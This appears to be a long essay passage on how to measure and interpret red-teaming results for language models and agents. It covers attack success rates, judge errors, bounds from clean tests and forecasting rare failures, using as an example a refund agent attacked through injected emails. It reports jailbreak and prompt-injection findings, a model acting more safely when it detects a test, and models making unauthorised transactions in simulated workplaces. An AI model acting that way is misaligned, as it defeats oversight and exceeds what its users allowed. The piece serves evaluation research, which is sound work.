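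Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues measured this variation between attacks in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025). They generated 384 attacks on an application built on GPT-4o and repeated each one 50 times. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked much more often. The usual single-attempt ASR is the average of the 384 individual rates, so it doesn't show that some attacks were much more reliable than others.

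Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the variation between requests to predict what happens after many attempts. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the family of curves that CART uses to choose its tests, with parameters α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*,

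ASR after *N* attempts ≈ 1 − *C* / *N*ᵅ, where *C* = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, so the ASR climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, while a simpler method was off by 12. The prediction holds only for one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of requests. It also assumes that attempts at the same request are independent, which isn't true of a person who learns from each refusal.

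The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. When Feng and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, one that made small random changes to the text had a lower success rate than another at first, but a higher one by the fifteenth attempt. A developer who suspends accounts after three attempts should therefore use a different ranking from one who can't limit attempts.

### When the judge is wrong

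So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a fraction *a* of the responses and add TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Failures make up the other 1 − *a* and add FPR × (1 − *a*). Therefore

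expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a system has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. Of 1,000 responses, 10 are real successes, and the judge counts 9 of them. It also counts about 50 of the 990 failures. The expected ASR is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the reported successes are false. If the developer fixed every weakness, the measured ASR would fall only to 5%.

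Solving the equation for *a* gives a correction:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At low success rates, a small error in the judge's estimated FPR can change the corrected rate a lot. If the true FPR were 4% instead of 5%, the same measured 5.85% would imply a success rate of 2.2%, and if it were 5.5%, the implied rate would be 0.4%. Having a person read all the reported successes would work better here, since there are only about 58. This would remove the false positives but wouldn't recover the successes that the judge missed.

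A judge with the same error rates on every system could still rank the systems correctly, but its error rates can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASR is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal the problem.

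Published results contain similar differences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper whose judges often counted one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining requests as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% and 36%. The problem is not specific to these models, which developers have since replaced.

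*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the responses that are hardest to classify. The researchers attacked four openly available models, kept the responses that one automated judge had scored as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People agreed that 1,437 were harmful, which is 22% by the paper's counts, although its text gives the figure as 78%. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on another's.

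These figures exaggerate how unreliable judges are in ordinary use, because the selection removed the refusals that any judge would recognise. But they do describe the responses that matter most for an ASR, which are those that at least one judge would count as successes.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found more favourable results on two other collections of human-labelled responses. The HarmBench classifier was right 88% of the time on the collection that included refusals. JADES, the best of the six judges, had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. One of the collections came from the research that introduced JADES, but JADES also ranked first on the other. If only 1% of attacks truly succeeded, a false positive rate of 5.8% would still produce more than five false successes for every real one. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time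 on the collection without refusals, but only 65% of the successes it counted were real.

False positives inflate a success rate more when an attack makes repeated attempts. If a judge has a 5% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 50 attempts on 92% of goals, even for a system that never produces anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. The attack had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the team multiplied each rate by the share of reported successes that were real. False positives could also explain some of the 83% for repeated plain requests, since an automated judge scored those too.

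### What counts as success

A judge can be accurate only relative to some definition of success, and many papers don't give one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model.

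Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, which GCG had drawn from two older Llama models. One of the researchers labelled every response using a written rule and found 48 successes. The table gives results for five of the judges.

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
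| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written. This difference was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI Moderation, a filter for harmful text, made Llama 3 look less safe. It flagged 34 of that model's harmless responses, 32 of which were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The filter is given only the response, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous.

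Averaged over both models, OpenAI Moderation gave an ASR of 5.6%, close to the 4.6% from human labels. But only 13 of the 58 successes it reported matched the human labels. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the similar ASR did not show that it had classified the responses correctly.

Judges disagree partly because they have different ideas of harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as an obvious parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between *instruction compliance* (the model did what the request asked) and *harmful consequence* (the result could cause harm). The pirate story arguably shows compliance without a harmful consequence. Their own rule depends on severity. For weapons or hacking, relevant steps count even if they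 wouldn't work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm.

Even with the same judge, the cutoff for success can change the ASR. One judge in the experiment scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

The human labels are one person's judgements of English responses from old models, and Wan and colleagues don't present them as the truth. But the disagreements among the judges don't depend on those labels. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, most of them clear failures, and split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. The ASR of a system that usually refuses therefore depends heavily on a small number of disputed cases.

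The requests can also be badly chosen. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly would not for two, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on such a list may only mean that the model answers requests it has no good reason to refuse.

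### A forbidden answer and a useful one

Suppose someone asks a model how to build a bomb, and it agrees but gives a recipe for a sauce. Wan and colleagues use a similar case to explain their labelling rule, which counts the attack as failed. A judge that only checks for refusals could count it as a success. More realistic cases are harder to classify, because a model may give forbidden instructions that are fluent but wrong, and only an expert might notice the errors.

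Some judges try to account for usefulness. StrongREJECT, as Mu describes it, scores refusals zero and rates other responses on how convincing and specific they are. JADES divides the request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each, and weights the scores by importance. Both did better than judges that gave a single verdict. But a convincing and specific answer can still be false. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately counted instructions that wouldn't work as successes, provided the model had tried to comply.

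Testing usefulness directly requires questions with known answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. An ASR that counted every non-refusal as a success would have greatly overstated what an attacker gained from the jailbreaks that reduced accuracy most.

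Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable one, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Across all the models, losses were larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall, averaging 21.8% on the set at the reasoning extreme and 12.0% on the set at the recall extreme. In a preliminary test on an agent's task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%, so the small loss on multiple-choice questions may not extend to longer work.

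Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe. This seems right for the most capable models, since the assumption would be least reliable where a correct answer could do the most damage. But a correct answer to an exam question isn't a harmful act. In the formula for expected harm, getting past the refusal counts towards *s*, while the quality of the answer affects *u*, the chance that a success leads to additional harm.

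### Averages over attack families

An overall ASR also depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers made. Suppose the shop is choosing between two versions of its agent, with these invented results:

| Attack family | Share of test attempts | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in the chat window | 80% | 2% | 6% |
| Indirect prompt injection by email | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | 10% | 1% | 5% |
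| Overall ASR | | 4.7% | 6.3% |

Version A looks better overall, and it is better in two of the three families. But email injections succeed against it almost one time in three, which its 4.7% average doesn't show. If half of real attacks came by email and 40% through the chat window, reweighting the same results to match would give version A a rate of 15.9% and version B a rate of 7.9%. With extraction fixed at 10% of attacks, version B is better whenever emails make up more than a sixth of the total.

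The right weights depend on the purpose. To estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year, the shop should use the mix of attacks it expects. To estimate losses, it should also give more weight to families that can move money. A thief who knows about the email weakness will use it every time. Against a well-informed attacker, the best single figure is therefore the highest success rate among the families, which is 30% for version A and 10% for version B. Equal weights are no more neutral, because splitting email injection into two families would raise its share of the total weight from a third to a half.

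The overall rates from the two large competitions also depend on such weights, and the contestants had no reason to reproduce the mix of attacks that a shop or hospital would face.

Success rates are hard to compare across kinds of harm because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, test sets rarely match the difficulty of their requests. If a model fails more often on fraud than on hate speech, the fraud requests may have been milder. Drawing both sets from real user requests would help, because the difference in failure rates would then reflect how the system behaves in use.

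### What to report with a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both recommend fuller reporting. Taken together with the problems above, their advice implies that a published ASR should come with at least the following:

- the rule for success, with examples of borderline cases and any cutoff
- the attack goals and where they came from
- what the attackers knew, could touch and could revise, and whether they developed the attacks on the same goals
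- the unit counted, the number of attempts per goal, and when attempts stopped
- the version and settings of the system, including which safeguards were on
- the judge, and its error rates for each system and type of attack
- the counts for each attack family, as well as any weights behind the total

The shop could report most of this in a short paragraph. For instance, it could say that testers tried to get undeserved refunds from the August version of the agent with all its filters on. They could only send email, and in each of 40 scenarios they had up to 50 attempts and could revise their emails after each one. A program checked the payment records and found at least one undeserved refund in six scenarios, and a person confirmed all six. From this, a reader can tell that the ASR of 15% is per scenario and isn't comparable with a rate of 3% per attempt.

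The individual results are also worth keeping. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier ones weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates. With a log of every attempt, someone else could compute the success rate after one attempt or ten, or apply a different judge.

### Finding failures without measuring a rate

Many red-teamers would reply that their job is to find failures nobody expected, not to measure anything, and that a rate would be a distraction. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They describe such red-teaming as a kind of existence proof and aim their criticism at people who turn the results into numbers and compare them.

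An existence proof is enough when one failure would settle the question. If the shop believes its agent can't refund the wrong customer, a single confirmed case disproves that, and the developers can start on a fix without knowing whether the attack works 5% or 50% of the time. The same applies if the shop has decided in advance that any reproducible leak of payment details will stop the release. The testers still need a clear definition of failure and someone to confirm that it occurred, but they don't need a representative sample of attacks.

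A list of failures is not enough to choose between two agents, to show that a repair lowered the risk, or to estimate *s*. If testers found 20 failures in July and 10 in August, the agent may have improved, or the testers may have tried fewer attacks.

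## How much a passed test proves

Suppose that in September the shop's testers send the repaired agent 520 hostile emails, each in a fresh session, and it never pays an undeserved refund. The attacks' measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An agent that pays out on one such email in a thousand would pass this test more often than not.

### Zero failures in *n* trials

As with repeated attempts, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials, each with harm rate *p*, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

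95% upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

If 520 trials produce no failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If a million comparable emails arrived, a rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 undeserved refunds, though the test result is also consistent with none. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. These figures assume an accurate judge. If the judge missed half the failures, the bound would double.

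### What a clean result does to the odds

The upper bound doesn't show how much a clean result should raise anyone's confidence in the agent. To work that out, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system is unsafe and has harm rate *p*. Under the other, it is acceptable and has a lower rate, which in most of the paper's examples is *p*/2. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

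Λ = ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

To get the odds that a system is unsafe after it passes a test, multiply the earlier odds by Λ, the probability that an unsafe system would pass divided by the probability that an acceptable one would. If an unsafe system causes harm in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, Λ is 0.07 after 520 trials without harm. Someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should now put the probability that it is unsafe at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. For a fixed number of trials, passing proves less as harm becomes rarer, because an unsafe system becomes almost as likely to pass as an acceptable one.

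Kaur calls a clean result from an unsafe system a "false certification". If the system has probability *p* of failing each trial, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n* gives the number of trials that limits the probability of a false certification to 5%.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Chance that it passes 520 trials | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean trials | Trials that hold false certification below 5% |
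|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 29,956 |

A system can pass a test that keeps false certification below 5% and still have a more than 5% chance of being unsafe. A system with a 1% harm rate has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without harm, while one with an acceptable rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.22, so if the two rates were equally likely before the test, a system that passes has an 18% probability of being unsafe. Requiring 299 clean trials before release would also hold back 78% of systems with the acceptable rate.

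Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 trials needed at a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A system with a 0.1% harm rate would pass StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Comparing two systems takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the largest suite gives only a 59% chance.

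Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite, although one suite measures excessive refusal and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what conclusions a test of a given size can support, but not which of these tests are good. The true rates for the most dangerous kinds of misuse are largely unmeasured, so nobody knows which row of the table applies to them.

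Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 trials, this is true when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. For example, at an unsafe rate of 1%, an unsafe system should fail about five times in 520 trials and an acceptable one two or three times. One failure is then evidence that the system is acceptable, though weaker evidence than no failures. The comparison applies only to questions about rates, not to whether a failure is possible at all.

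Kaur concludes that, for very rare harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. If developers can run at most 100,000 trials, a test with no failures cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by less than half when the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and the 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition recorded about 1.8 million attempts, though these were not independent.

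### What a failed campaign proves

Skilled testers revise their attacks as they go, so a harm rate per prompt doesn't describe their work well. Kaur instead considers the whole campaign and gives it two probabilities of success, *q*₁ against an unsafe system and *q*₀ against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀). Kaur measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds:

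evidence from a failed campaign = |log₂((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))|

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, a failed campaign divides the odds by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence, because it is equally likely with either kind of system. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, it provides about 0.6 bits. Kaur chose all these values to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any real red team.

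How much a passed test proves depends on how likely an unsafe system is to pass and how likely an acceptable one is. An attack success rate can't substitute for these two probabilities. Even if a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems, its failure to break a new system proves little unless it usually fails against acceptable ones too. Both probabilities also depend on the testing budget. A ten-minute campaign would fail against almost any system, and good testers with enough time would break almost any system. The most useful budget is in between, where testers usually break unsafe systems but not acceptable ones.

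A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on what the tester learned from the ones before. If the tester never thinks of hiding text in an attachment, all hundred attempts will miss that weakness. If all hundred fail, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. Treating the campaign as a single trial gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability that another such campaign would succeed. Three failed campaigns would lower that bound only to 63%. To count as separate trials, campaigns need different testers, or at least fresh starts with no shared notes. Even then, two teams that have read the same papers may overlook the same attack.

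Estimating *q*₁ requires a reference system that evaluators know to be vulnerable. Without one, they can't tell whether a campaign failed because the target was robust or because the testers were poor. The shop can use the agent that fell for the kettle email as its reference, by restoring it and giving it to testers who haven't heard about the theft. If nine out of ten campaigns against the old agent succeed, that suggests a *q*₁ of 0.9, but with only ten campaigns the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to over 0.99. If *q*₁ is 0.56 and *q*₀ is still 0.1, a failed campaign against the new agent provides only about one bit of evidence.

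The old agent may also be too easy a reference. If the repaired agent has a subtler weakness, testers are less likely to find it, and a *q*₁ based on the old agent overstates what their failure proves. Kaur points out that the same happens if the target model behaves better when it detects a test. Measuring *q*₀ is harder still, because evaluators must first agree that some system is acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on *q*₀, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. Kaur found that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

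### How much evidence is enough

The amount of evidence a developer needs depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Kaur derives a threshold from *L*, the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice when

P(unsafe) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

Rearranging this gives odds of at most 1/*L* that the system is unsafe. Those odds equal the odds before the test, *O*₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The test result is therefore strong enough if

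Λ ≤ 1 / (*L* × *O*₀)

Suppose a wrong release would cost the shop $500,000 and a needless delay $5,000, so *L* is 100. If the shop thinks its agent is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, *O*₀ is 1 and the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. By Kaur's calculations, that takes 915 clean trials if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Three failed campaigns would also be enough if *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1. Two would give a ratio of 1/81, slightly above the threshold.

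These numbers depend heavily on what the shop believed beforehand. If it had put the odds that the agent was unsafe at 1 to 10, the threshold would be 0.1, and 4,602 trials would be enough at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. At odds of 1 to 100, it could release the agent without testing. A developer can therefore reduce the testing it needs by choosing optimistic prior odds, which is a good reason for someone else to check them. The numbers also depend on what counts as acceptable. If only a harm rate of zero were acceptable, the shop would need about half as many trials, because an acceptable system would then always pass.

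The rule is still useful because developers must state these assumptions to apply it. However, it covers only release and delay, so a shop that could release its agent without the refund tool would have to add that option to the comparison.

### Similar prompts and unfamiliar requests

Most large prompt sets contain many variations on a few templates. If the agent resists one version of a template, it will probably resist the next, so the second result adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

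effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If the shop's 520 emails came from templates with 25 versions each and ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

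Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge considered harmful. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful ones. The rate per response is more relevant than the rate per prompt, because users receive individual responses. It could have been anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all their responses were harmful.

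A prompt that gets one safe response can also get harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several openly available models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% with the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings.

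A model can pass a test that leaves out such wordings, however often they occur in use. The upper bound carries over to deployment only if the requests there are similar to those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. On average, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the users' messages. The tests therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they were never meant to. It matters more whether they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

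Testing a model on realistic conversations reduces the mismatch between testing and real use, but it doesn't make rare events easier to observe. OpenAI does this with its deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves under realistic conditions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that its estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

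Tests and deployment can also differ in how far a failed attempt sets back the attacker or agent. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study evaluations of dangerous tasks with several steps. Complete successes are too rare to observe, so evaluators place an agent at the start of each step and test whether it can complete that step. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can conclude with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they can conclude this for only up to 10 attempts.

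The difference is so large because the record is compatible with a success rate of about 9% at each step. Four successes in a row would then be very unlikely, but an agent that keeps its progress only needs four successes in total. Both figures also assume that an agent is no more likely to pass a step when it gets there on its own than when evaluators place it there. The evaluation doesn't test this assumption.

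### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting failures doesn't measure how close the system came to failing. Two requests may both get a refusal, though one has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-hundred chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that the test was too small to reveal.

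They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every request in the test set.
2. Convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
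4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, a developer could predict, before seeing any harmful answers, that the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of about 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

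Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

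The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could make little practical difference. This was partly because the team usually measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. When the highest probability stayed below 50% in the test but exceeded it in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

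The method assumes that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, which would break this assumption. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They think the line could extend further, but nobody has checked it at the scale of a service that receives billions of requests.

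A later test was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts from real chatbot conversations that had been marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which made the models look safer than they were. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only eight times larger than the test set. These were fairly small open models, and the harm was mild.

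Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast fails if the line bends beyond the test data, or if deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of request that the test set lacks. They illustrated the second problem with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Attack strings found by a search algorithm made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. When the test set contains none, its ten highest scores come from weaker attacks, and a line through them can't predict the stronger ones. The forecast can't account for an attack family missing from the test, just as resistance to known families doesn't guarantee resistance to a held-out one.

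Schwarzer and Niekum's solution was to train the model so that its worst results would follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. But training a model against a risk score can make the score less informative, since the model may learn to fail in ways that the score doesn't measure. They checked for such failures by looking for passwords later in the replies and found none, but they tested only models with four billion parameters.

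Angell and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating the elicitation probabilities more accurately. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. An answer that the unsafe version gives 10% of the time and the original 0.001% of the time gets a weight of 1/10,000. This technique, importance sampling, matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers generally can't use it on a closed model.

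With these estimates, a test set predicted the worst-case risk on unseen requests well. But the team had reworded each of 309 requests 25 times, then randomly assigned 30% of the results to the test set and 70% to the deployment set. Most of the unseen requests were probably rewordings of requests in the test set. The deployment set was also little more than twice as large as the test set. The result supports forecasting risk for more requests of a familiar kind, which is much easier than the problem Schwarzer and Niekum posed.

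Other methods look for rare failures in stages. Eshra and colleagues draw random prompts, keep those with the worst results, search for similar prompts whose results are at least as bad, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, reaching the target after three stages implies a probability of about one in a thousand. They used it to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating the probabilities as rates in real use. Such estimates could help a developer compare two models on the same distribution, but they can't replace *s* in the formula for expected harm.

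The best way to estimate the probability of a rare event can also depend on whether an overestimate or an underestimate would do more harm. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using very small language models. Some methods often estimated zero because they never found an input that triggered the event. Among the methods that avoided this, one was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. Another tended to overestimate and did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. The method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice if a wrong release would be 100 times as bad for a developer as a needless delay.

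## From test results to a release decision

In October the shop's testers write a new set of hostile emails, and 0.5% of their attempts get the repaired support agent to pay an undeserved refund. Somebody now has to decide whether the agent goes back into service. The 0.5% describes particular attacks on a copy of the agent, so it supports release only together with four premises:

1. The attack families tested cover the attacks to be expected.
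2. The testers' skill, access and effort matched those of real attackers.
3. The system released is the one tested, and it stays that way.
4. The harm from attacks that still succeed is tolerable.

### Objections and replies

Coverage is easy to question because attackers aren't limited to the testers' list. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance, or have caused public controversy. They add that most collections of hostile prompts are in English. A shop that tested its agent only in English would know little about how it handles emails in Polish, even if it had tried every attack family in its taxonomy.

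The shop can reply that it doesn't need to foresee every attack if it limits what a successful one can do. A cap on refunds works against unknown attack families as well as known ones. The shop can also test the agent with attacks it kept out of development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and that Astra still refused most of the requests. This is better evidence than resistance to familiar attacks, although OpenAI chose both the attackers and the goals.

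The premise about effort has a different problem, which is that the shop's testers have two weeks, while fraudsters can keep trying for as long as the agent is in service. The usual reply is that testers make up for the shorter time with better access. OpenAI's jailbreak tests, for example, attack the model without the classifiers that protect the released product. The reply is reasonable, but nobody seems to know how many weeks of an outsider's attempts equal a day of testing without classifiers. OpenAI partly avoids the question by reporting how well the model resists adaptive attackers who are allowed different numbers of attempts. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*, and readers can choose the *n* they find realistic.

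Small changes to a system after testing can mean that the results no longer apply to the version released. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and measured how often they made transactions without authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 38.0%, but it fell to 7.4% when OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. A company that tested with this policy and then released the system without it would be releasing a much riskier system, even though the model was the same. Developers can avoid this problem by recording the exact configuration they tested and repeating the tests when it changes. This doesn't work for a model with public weights, such as Reflection AI's Beam, because anyone can remove its safeguards. The developer of such a model should test the least protected version that a user could easily make.

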